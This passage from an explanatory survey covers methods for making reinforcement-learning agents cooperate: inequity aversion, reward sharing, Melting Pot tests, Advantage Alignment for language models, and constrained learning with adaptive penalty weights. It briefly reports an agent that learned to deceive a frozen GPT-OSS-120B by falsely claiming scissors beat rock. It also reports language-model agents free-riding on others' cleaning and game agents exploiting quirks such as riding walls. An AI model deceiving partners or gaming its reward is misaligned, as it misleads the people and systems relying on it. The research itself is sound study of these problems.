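In Cleanup, inequity aversion made rewards more equal but hardly increased them. In Harvest, the selfish agents all had low rewards because they had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of the episode. Since those rewards were already almost perfectly equal, a penalty on inequality had almost nothing to correct.

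Wei and colleagues' own method adds altruism, so that an agent gains whenever its partner does. It replaces the agent's return with

(w × R₁^ρ + (1 − w) × R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R₁ is the agent's own return, R₂ is its partner's, w sets how selfish the agent is and ρ how much it dislikes inequality. With w = 0.5 and ρ = 1, this is a plain average, so returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5, the same as returns of 5 and 5. With ρ = 0.5, the unequal pair is worth only (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1)² = 4, and the equal pair is still worth 5.

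Both agents cleaned the river regularly in nine of ten training runs with this method, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. Varying w and ρ separately showed that in Cleanup, more altruism increased cleaning, while a stronger dislike of inequality led the agents to divide the work more evenly without changing the total. In Harvest, altruism kept the apples growing. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference there, and an extreme value of −10 helped only partly.

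These results are a weaker test of inequity aversion than they may appear. Wei and colleagues searched for good values of w and ρ in each game, but they don't report which α and β they gave the inequity-averse agents. The Harvest figures come from one training run per method. The experiment also used only two agents instead of five and a different learning algorithm, so it's hard to say why the envy term protected the apples in Hughes and colleagues' work but not here. The evidence about altruism and fairness in Harvest is more useful, since it matches what one would expect from the formula.

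### Agents that are better placed

An agent may also earn more than the others without exploiting anyone. In a side experiment, Hughes and colleagues placed two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room had a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Selfish agents never pressed it, because it gained them nothing, but agents with the envy term did, even though the neighbour had more apples only because of where it started.

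*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in games where agents differ. In one version of Harvest, five agents get 1.5 for each apple and five get 0.5, with α = 3 and β = 0.05. If all ten pick at the same careful rate, the first five might have a smoothed reward of 3 and the others 1. Each low-reward agent then trails five of its nine companions by 2, so its average shortfall is 10/9 and it loses about 3.3 on every step. Each high-reward agent loses about 0.06. The low-reward agents therefore receive nearly all of the penalty, although every agent is cooperating.

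A low-reward agent could shrink the gap by shooting the others, which in this version removes them from play for 25 steps. In training, the low-reward agents instead stopped moving altogether, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute the low-reward agents' inactivity to the size of the penalty.

Shooting did become a problem under a related method called social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target. High-reward and low-reward agents fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play, evidently because the low-reward agents were aiming at them.

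Demir and colleagues' remedy is to measure each agent against its own record. They replace the smoothed reward with

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢ,min) / (eᵢ,max − eᵢ,min)

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that agent has had so far. If the high-reward agents' smoothed rewards have ranged from 0 to 6 and the low-reward agents' from 0 to 2, then 3 and 1 both become 0.5, and nobody pays a penalty.

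They also gave each type of agent its own multiplier for α and β, so that a designer can hold the more powerful agents to a stricter standard. Agents no longer need constant access to everyone's rewards. Each agent keeps estimates of the others' rewards and updates them from the agents it can observe, including the latest information those agents have about the rest.

With all three changes, the low-reward agents in Harvest became active again, there was less shooting, and neither type spent noticeably more time out of play. The revised method also did better in Coins, a game for two agents of different colours. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. In a version with unequal rewards and penalties, selfish agents took every coin they could and their average return fell to zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced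 some cooperation, and the revised method taught both agents to take only coins of their own colour.

These experiments tested the three changes together, so they don't show how much the new fairness measure achieved by itself. The measure can also miss exploitation, because it scales each agent's reward by the range of what that agent has earned, which may not be what it could have earned fairly. An agent that has earned a lot by exploiting others has a high maximum, and its victims have low ones. If the exploiter's smoothed reward is 3 with a maximum of 6, and a victim's is 1 with a maximum of 2, both again score 0.5 and the exploiter receives no penalty.

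The designer also has to choose more numbers. Demir and colleagues set the multipliers by hand, at values from 4 to 13.5 for inequity aversion. Even without these multipliers, the same formula needed different weights in each game, and the best α they found was 0.05 in Coins and 3 in Harvest.

Diminishing rewards, a simpler design from 2018, makes each apple worth less to an agent the more it has already collected, without comparing agents. If the first apple were worth 1 and each later one 10 percent less than the one before, the tenth would be worth about 0.39, and no agent could earn more than 10 in total. This reduces the gain from driving others away. But cleaning a river would still earn nothing directly, and an agent that had collected few apples would have almost the full incentive to take the last one in a patch.

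### Rewards that change for everyone

Sometimes the rewards change for all agents at once, perhaps because demand for a product rises or a sensor wears out. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of encouraging cooperation while altering the rewards during training.

A penalty of fixed size can stop working when rewards change, just as a fixed collision penalty fails when ramming becomes more profitable. One of the methods tested, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in the tests, a defector gets 0 against a cooperator, who gets −3. Two cooperators get −1 each, and two defectors get −2 each. A token has to be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice. If all the payoffs become ten times as large, it has to be worth at least 10. MATE was among the most cooperative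 methods when rewards stayed the same, but in most tests with changing rewards it became much less cooperative, sometimes less so than selfish learners.

Inequity aversion should cope better in principle. If every reward is multiplied by 10, every gap is too, so the whole modified reward grows in proportion and the ranking of policies stays the same. (The 50-point fine in Cleanup and Harvest is a fixed amount, though, and would deter much less if an apple were worth 100.)

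Inequity aversion nevertheless failed in Altmann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, with both the original payoffs and larger ones. They used the weights from Hughes and colleagues, α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. In their payoff table, a defector that meets a cooperator finishes 3 ahead, so guilt lowers its payoff from 0 to −3β. Mutual cooperation gives −1, so β must exceed one third before cooperating is the better response to a cooperator, and this threshold is the same at any scale. Envy makes the problem worse because it lowers the exploited cooperator's payoff from −3 to −18, and the game offers no way to punish the defector. The weights were therefore wrong for this game even with the original payoffs, and the result is weak evidence about how scale affects the method.

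Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has no such weights. When a step goes at least as well as an agent expected, the agent reports its reward to nearby agents. Each replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each agent that replied subtracts the lowest reply it gave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector reports 0 and the exploited cooperator, whose average is −3, replies with −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does, even if all payoffs grow or shrink together.

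The researchers tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of the coin game and Harvest with 12 agents. Steady growth, decay and sudden jumps in the rewards hardly affected DRIVE. When the rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped as they came close to zero and then recovered.

DRIVE depends on honest reports, since a defector that reports nothing keeps its gain. Altmann and colleagues' analysis also assumes that the agents are alike. If two agents both cooperate and report, but one steadily earns 3 and the other 1, the replies are −2 and 2. The better-placed agent ends up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the other with 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. So DRIVE can punish an agent for being more able, even though it copes with a change of scale that applies to everyone.

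### How much reward agents must share

Sharing rewards avoids this problem, because no agent gains from another's loss. Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a proportion s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ

A game's self-interest level is the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. If the level is high, a little sharing is enough. In Leibo and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. An agent facing a cooperator keeps 4s if it defects and gets 3 if it cooperates. An agent facing a defector receives 4(1 − s) if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Cooperation is better in both cases if s is below 0.75, so each agent has to give away just over a quarter of its reward.

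Nobody can calculate the level this way for a game like Harvest, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with seven selfish agents and reduced s in stages to see when the agents would stop acting selfishly. The table gives the group's total reward, averaged over five runs, for values of s near the turning point.

| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
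|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They chose the largest share whose result was not statistically worse than the best one. This put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. An agent could therefore value its own apple about 2.5 times as much as any one companion's in Commons Harvest, but only about twice as much in Clean Up. After training with shared rewards, one Clean Up agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the apples the others picked.

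The difference between the two games is less certain than the ranges suggest. For Clean Up, the test comparing 0.29 with 0.25 gave a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues used a significance cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same range. The level also depends on where training starts. Agents that had never learned selfish habits in a group learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though they took longer.

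A designer who wanted one setting for both games could choose 0.25, which gave the best result in Clean Up and a result not reliably worse than the best in Commons Harvest. Inequity aversion has no evident equivalent, since Cleanup needed guilt and Harvest needed envy. But 0.25 is a setting for seven agents in these two games. Groups of two to four selfish agents managed Commons Harvest without sharing, and sharing more than necessary makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions earned the reward.

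In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the group's total. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when its companions eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore does better to choose green, although the points alone make the game look like a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues discovered this only after training agents and comparing what cooperative and selfish ones earned.

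## Cooperative agents among unfamiliar partners

If the agents that Willis and colleagues trained had divided their rewards equally, each would have received the group's average. This is the simplest general-purpose social objective, since it names nothing in any particular game and leaves the designer no weights to choose:

Rᵢ′ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation became the better choice once each agent gave away just over a quarter of its reward, so an equal split is more than enough. But the agents share rewards only during training. If one of them later meets a defector that keeps its own payoff, it still cooperates and receives 0 while the defector receives 4.

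### Testing agents with partners they have not met

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of games to measure how well agents' trained policies transfer to unfamiliar players. Each test combines a substrate, which is the map and its physical rules, with a background population of ready-made players. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the substrate for any length of time, but only with one another. They then play alongside the background population without further learning.

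A test's score is the average reward of the focal agents, excluding the background players. It is then rescaled so that the worst agent in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually a player that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on that test. If the random player earns 10 and the exploiter earns 60, an agent that earns 35 scores 0.5.

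In some tests the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In others they are the minority and have to adapt to how a larger group behaves. A third kind of test has no background players and uses copies of one trained agent for every player, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues observed would fail this test, because all seven copies would clean the river and none would collect apples.

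Leibo and colleagues trained many of the background players using rewards tailored to events in one game, such as cleaning or eating, and combined the resulting behaviours with a few lines of code. For example, one player in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning. Tailored rewards suited this purpose because each player had to behave in a particular way in a single game.

The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary, selfish version and a "prosocial" version that received the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. In all these tests, the agents met new partners in a familiar environment.

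*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more than 50 substrates and three training runs on each instead of one. Prosocial agents again did worse overall but were again the only ones to beat random play significantly in Clean Up. They also did best in two versions of Commons Harvest, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Stag Hunt, a game in which two players gain most by hunting together but a lone hunter gets nothing.

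In the original suite, two of the three prosocial versions scored close to random in Stag Hunt. By the second release, both the tests and the algorithms had changed, and the simplest algorithm had moved from last place to first. The result for any single game may therefore depend heavily on the learning algorithm and the choice of partners. The rescaled scores can also be misleading: in Coins, none of the agents learned to cooperate, but their scores looked good because the random player did so badly.

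### Two weaknesses of a shared reward

A shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions were useful. In the seven-player game Clean Up, if the reward is shared, each agent receives one seventh of a point for every apple that any player eats. An agent that does nothing still collects its share, so its reward gives it little evidence that it should start working. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem.

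Leibo and colleagues suspect that the shared reward hindered learning in Chemistry, a group of games about carrying molecules to where they can react, because the prosocial agents did poorly there even in training. They suspect the same in their cooking games, but the selfish agents also failed to learn those, so the shared reward may not be the cause. In Clean Up, a faint signal may have been enough to help, since a prosocial cleaner at least gets a seventh of the reward for each apple that its work produces.

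The other weakness appears only with new partners. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, where two players gain by making the same choice but prefer different ones, two of the prosocial versions did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random in the tests. Poor credit assignment can't easily explain this, since the agents had learned the game. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the agents had practised only with other cooperators, so they had learned nothing about dealing with a defector.

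The focal score measures only the focal agents' reward. Background players generally earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both are aggressive, the background players' average reward rose greatly, although rewards were distributed slightly less equally among them. If the intended objective includes the partners' welfare, the focal score understates how well the prosocial agents did.

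A high score may also be weak evidence of cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 unseen Melting Pot tests. The winner reportedly used a hand-written policy for particular substrates, which was possible because only the partners were secret. The leading entries were also more likely to score well in tests that required no prosocial ability. Tešić and colleagues inferred those abilities with a statistical model that relied on labels for what each test required, so their evidence about any one entry is indirect.

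### Cooperating only with cooperators

An agent can cooperate without being exploited if it makes its cooperation conditional. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 against a constant defector, and the defector gets 40. Tit-for-tat is exploited only in the first round, so it gets 9 and the defector gets 13. A partner that cooperates with tit-for-tat throughout gets 30. Tit-for-tat therefore limits its own loss and gives a learning partner a reason to cooperate.

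The rule is harder to apply in a game where no single move counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents had to judge a partner by how its play affected their own rewards. In two recent methods, agents learn conditional behaviour during training.

### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to play three two-player games. The first was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves renamed A and B to make it harder for the models to recognise. The second was a negotiation over hats, books and balls. The third, Trust-and-Split, also let the players send each other messages.

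In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. After each player sends one message, both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The best joint strategy is to be honest about the hands and give every coin to the winner, so that each player scores 100 in half the rounds and averages 50. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5.

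When each model learned from its own reward, play became greedy in all three games and across several model families. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which gives the same ranking of policies as the average. The table compares these agents with agents trained with Advantage Alignment, their conditional method.

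| Players in Trust-and-Split | Average reward of the first | Average reward of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward and summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

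The agents with a summed reward played almost perfectly together, but a greedy partner exploited them easily. They averaged 17.5 against that partner, while an agent that gave up only the coins it valued less would have averaged 25. They must therefore also have asked for too few of the coins that were worth 10 to them.

Advantage Alignment leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent learns from it. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t, written A¹ₜ, with

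A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage from the same step, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing recently. If it is positive, training reinforces actions that help the partner, and if it is negative, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and the agent is considering a generous action with an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for its partner. If the agent's only earlier advantage was 2, one step ago, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the total is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 3.86, so training encourages the action. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −5.86 and training discourages it. The formula has no terms for coins or hands, so a designer could use it unchanged in another game. It needs the partner's advantages,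 but only during training.

The resulting agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent answered a greedy request with a greedy one and went back to sharing after its partner did. Retaliating protected the agents but lowered their scores when they played each other, to an average of 41.6 together instead of 49.9. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The agents also still exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat, earning 134 in the negotiation game to such a partner's 102.7.

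As with GT Sophy, the choice of training partners affected the results. The agents trained against both current and earlier versions of themselves. When Piche and colleagues left out the earlier versions, the average score in the negotiation game fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy players score.

The researchers then froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new, selfish agent to earn as much as possible against it, and the new agent learned to cooperate. A similar agent trained against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to cheat. This agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins.

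These tests paired the agents with new partners, but only in games the agents had trained on. The method failed with a different language model, Olmo 3. When Piche and colleagues trained it on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's answers became malformed. The team had not adjusted the settings for Olmo, so the failure is evidence that this recipe is brittle, but it doesn't prove that Olmo can't learn to reciprocate.

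### Estimating what helps a partner

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* describes a method that does not need the partner's rewards even in training. The agent learns a Q-function, Q(s, a, b), which estimates its own future reward in state s if it takes action a and its partner takes action b. It also learns to predict b̂, the partner's response to each action it might take. It then imagines itself in the partner's place:

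Cooperative value = Q(s, a, b) + α × Q(s, b̂, a)

Defecting value = Q(s, a, b) − α × Q(s, b̂, a)

The second term in each formula is what the agent would expect to earn if the two players swapped actions, and α sets how much this term counts. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with α = 1 and a partner that will cooperate, cooperating has a cooperative value of 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting has 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner will defect, the values are 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. So the agent cooperates either way, as it would with a summed reward, and has the same weakness. Paired with a selfish agent trained by PPO, a standard algorithm, it averaged 0.7 in the repeated game while its partner averaged 3.7.

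To prevent this, the agent learns one policy from each formula and switches between them. At every step it compares the value of its partner's action with the value it would expect from a cooperative partner, and adds the shortfall to a running total that never drops below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. With a threshold of 5 and a shortfall of 2 per step, the total passes the threshold on the third step.

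Playing with a switching agent changed the PPO agent's behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two PPO agents earned a combined 2 per round, while a PPO agent and a switching agent earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the switching agent had trained beforehand or was still learning. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and receives the lower of the two numbers. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. A pre-trained switching agent and its PPO partner earned a combined 19.3 out of 20 in this game, compared with 16.8 when the switching agent was still learning and 14 for two PPO agents.

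The pre-trained agent already knew the game but had not encountered its partner or the partner's learning algorithm. The agent that was still learning had trained with its PPO partner from the start, so its result doesn't test transfer to an unfamiliar partner. In both cases the PPO agent kept learning and had time to discover that defection no longer increased its reward. Many real partners would not change so readily. Against a fixed policy like those in Melting Pot's background populations, switching could limit the agent's losses but could not teach its partner to cooperate.

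Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a version of Clean Up for two agents on a grid of 20 squares. A PPO agent earned the most with the agent that always cooperated (18), followed by the switching agent (16) and another PPO agent (14). These averages come from five runs and vary by up to 5 either way, so the order is uncertain. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the agent that always cooperated did. A zapped partner can't clean the river, so punishment may hurt both players.

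The method assumes that both players have the same actions and similar goals. It still worked when their payoffs differed, as long as they ranked the outcomes in the same order. But the researchers tuned every algorithm separately for each game, so they did not show that one choice of α, threshold and punishment length would work across games.

Both methods were also tested only with two players, where an agent can identify the player responsible. In a larger group that shares an orchard, an agent that retaliates against overpicking by overpicking also harms the players that held back.

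### Unfamiliar rules and unfamiliar partners

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested how well eight language models adapt, without reinforcement learning, to new five-player versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Each agent had to discover the rules by playing and kept notes that it could use in later trials. The researchers told every agent that only its own apples or points counted, so any cooperation had to come from the models themselves.

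In OpenCleanup, an agent needs the right tool to clear waste, and makes that tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs do something useful, and there are about 58 million ways to assign their effects. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how much reward it gives and how quickly another grows in its place. The rules are hidden in both games. The map and rules change between episodes but stay the same for the five trials within an episode. Each model played three episodes of each game.

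Guo and colleagues first placed teams of five copies of the same model in a new environment, so the partners were not strangers in the sense of Melting Pot. Almost every model did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first, once its agents had found some working tools. But as the trials went on, fewer agents did most of the cleaning. In one trial, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing, while another copy ate 39 apples without entering the river. The second copy noted that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup".

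Fewer cleaners can also mean a sensible division of labour. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 kept total cleaning high, and their rewards did not fall. Four other models, including GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol, cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less.

In OpenHarvest, every team stripped the orchard before the trial ended. Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Opus 5.5 also picked 72 percent of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 37 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although both had discovered about 76 percent of the payoffs by the last trial. Even when playing with its own copies, Opus 5.5 became less patient after the second trial. Nearly all of its agents concluded that apples they left to regrow would go to someone else.

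The researchers then put Opus 5.5 in a team with four different models, so that both the environment and the partners were new. In OpenCleanup, Opus kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus one, but Opus earned far less than it had among its copies. In OpenHarvest, Opus stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did with the weaker models.

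A further experiment may explain why Opus responded differently in the two games. Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the group's total and others to care only about their own score, and varied the number of each. In OpenHarvest, the selfish copies earned more regardless of how many others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, a single cooperative copy among selfish ones earned more than a member of an entirely selfish team, because nobody can eat until somebody cleans. An agent among free riders may therefore earn more if it keeps cleaning, but it gains nothing by sparing apples that others will take.

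OpenHarvest also lets agents punish one another. A zap sends the target back to a starting point and keeps it from acting for 12 steps, but the target loses no points. In one mixed game, Opus identified the rival that was stripping the most patches and zapped it. According to Opus's notes, one or two zaps did not stop the rival.

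## Limits in place of penalty weights: constrained learning in video games

Most of the remedies so far depend on a number someone has to choose, such as the weight of a collision penalty in Gran Turismo or the strength of guilt and envy in Harvest, and the right value tends to change with the game. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states how much of an unwanted behaviour is acceptable, and the learning algorithm searches for a penalty weight that keeps the agent within that limit. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) proposed this as a practical tool for game studios. Two of them did the work as interns at Ubisoft, whose skating agents had learned to ride the walls instead of scoring.

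### How a limit becomes a penalty weight

The agent has to find the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on J_C. The designer assigns a cost to each unwanted event. If each contact with an opponent has a cost of 1 and d is 0.3, the agent may make at most three contacts per ten races on average.

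A common way to solve the problem is to combine its two parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. While λ stays fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so the agent simply maximises J_R − λJ_C. That is an ordinary penalty with weight λ. The difference is that the algorithm keeps changing the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

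Here η is a step size. The weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. If the agent would stay within the limit without any penalty, λ drops to zero.

In the racing illustration, ramming earned 10 and always made contact, fair driving earned 6 with contact in one race in five, and timid driving earned 4 with none. Suppose the limit is 0.3, η is 1, and the agent finds the best policy for the current weight before each update. λ starts at 0, so the agent rams and exceeds the limit by 0.7. Each update adds 0.7 to λ, which reaches 5.6 after eight updates. Fair driving is now best and makes 0.1 less contact than the limit allows, so each update lowers λ by 0.1. After seven of these updates, λ is 4.9 and ramming is best again, and the next update returns λ to 5.6. From then on, the agent rams for one update in every eight. Its average contact is exactly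 0.3, but if the designer stops training while the agent is ramming, the finished agent rams in every race.

Real agents change more gradually, but they have the same problem. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note that the weight tends to oscillate and overshoot, so agents break their limits during training. The ordinary update responds to the total of past violations. Stooke and colleagues added terms for the size of the current violation and for how fast the cost is changing, as engineers do in many automatic controllers. This reduced the oscillation and made the method less sensitive to its settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still lists the need to retune for each environment as a weakness of both the ordinary update and this one.

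### Hand-picked weights and stated limits

In Roy and colleagues' main test, a game character has to reach a goal in a small arena. It should also look at a marker 90 percent of the time, stay out of lava 99 percent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 percent of the time. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each step on which the character broke a rule. They tested seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for 3 million steps with each combination of weights.

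With only the marker rule, all seven agents obeyed it and many also did well at reaching the goal. With the addition of the lava rule, which interferes much more with the character's route, only two of 49 agents obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 agents obeyed them all and performed well.

In the constrained version, Roy and colleagues gave each unwanted behaviour a cost of 1 on any step where it occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the character spends on that behaviour, so a designer can set the lava limit at 0.01 without knowing the scale of the reward. When costs were harder to interpret, other researchers had first trained an unconstrained agent to find typical values.

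Roy and colleagues added two more limits. The character could be off the ground at most 40 percent of the time and above a set speed at most 1 percent of the time. Agents learned to reach the goal while keeping to any one of the five limits, but when all five applied at once, they kept to the limits and never learned to reach the goal.

A safeguard against unstable training partly caused this failure. When an agent takes a long time to satisfy a limit, λ can grow until policy updates are so large that training collapses. The researchers demonstrated this by imposing an impossible limit, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps. To prevent such collapses, they rescaled the weights on the limits and the main reward so that the total is always 1. But when the agent breaks several limits, their weights take up nearly the whole total, leaving little for the main reward.

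They solved this by treating success as a limit too. The character had to reach the goal in at least 99 percent of episodes, and while it fell short, the weight on this limit rose and was applied to the main reward. The main reward includes a small bonus for getting closer to the goal, which the agent could learn from before it first succeeded. Agents trained this way satisfied all five limits and reached the goal. The method also worked with a second learning algorithm and in a much larger world with buildings, mountains and jump pads. In that world, an agent needed up to 50 million steps to learn the task under four limits.

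The 343 failed hand-weighted runs used about a billion steps in total, while a constrained run with five limits used 10 million. This comparison may overstate the saving, because each hand-weighted agent trained for only 3 million steps and some might have improved with 10 million. Roy and colleagues also didn't train new agents with the final learned weights held fixed, which would have shown whether the constrained agents did better because their weights were better or because the weights changed during training.

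### One weight for six robots

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, examined whether one fixed penalty weight can serve several tasks. They trained six simulated robots to move while limiting average motor torque to 25 percent, which would make real motors last longer. They compared four fixed weights (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100) with their method, RCPO, which starts the weight at zero and adjusts it more slowly than it adjusts the policy. Each cell of the table gives average torque, then return.

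| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-Cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

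A penalty weight of 0.1 worked for the Ant, left the Swimmer above the limit and wiped out the Half-Cheetah's return. A weight of 100 kept every robot except the Humanoid within the limit, but four of those five earned at least 85 percent less than without a penalty. Tessler and colleagues point out that a robot with a high return needs a large penalty to change its behaviour, but the same penalty can overwhelm the reward of a robot with a low return.

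The learned weight brought three of the six robots within the limit, and the other three finished slightly above it. It did badly with the Walker, which met the limit without any penalty and earned almost six times as much reward that way. In principle, λ should have settled near zero there. None of the fixed weights fell between 0.00001 and 0.1, and a value in that range might have worked for more of the robots.

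*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests that the workable penalty weight depends on the environment. Among the values tested, the largest fixed weight at which trained agents still earned more than 75 percent of their unpenalised return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two others and 30 in another two.

Starting the weight at zero also gives an agent time to learn the task before the penalty becomes large, much as Knox and colleagues later suggested for self-driving cars. But Tessler and colleagues' proof guarantees only that the agent ends up within the limit, and it assumes that the cost is within the limit wherever small changes to the policy can no longer reduce it. A robot can meet the limit by applying no torque, and a racing driver can meet it by staying away from every other car.

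### A trained policy under new conditions

The weight adapts to a new task only if the designer retrains the agent. After training, the policy is fixed, and nothing raises the penalty if the agent starts to exceed its limit. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such policies transfer, using agents that recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained eight constrained algorithms, including RCPO, on one patient and tested them on nine others.

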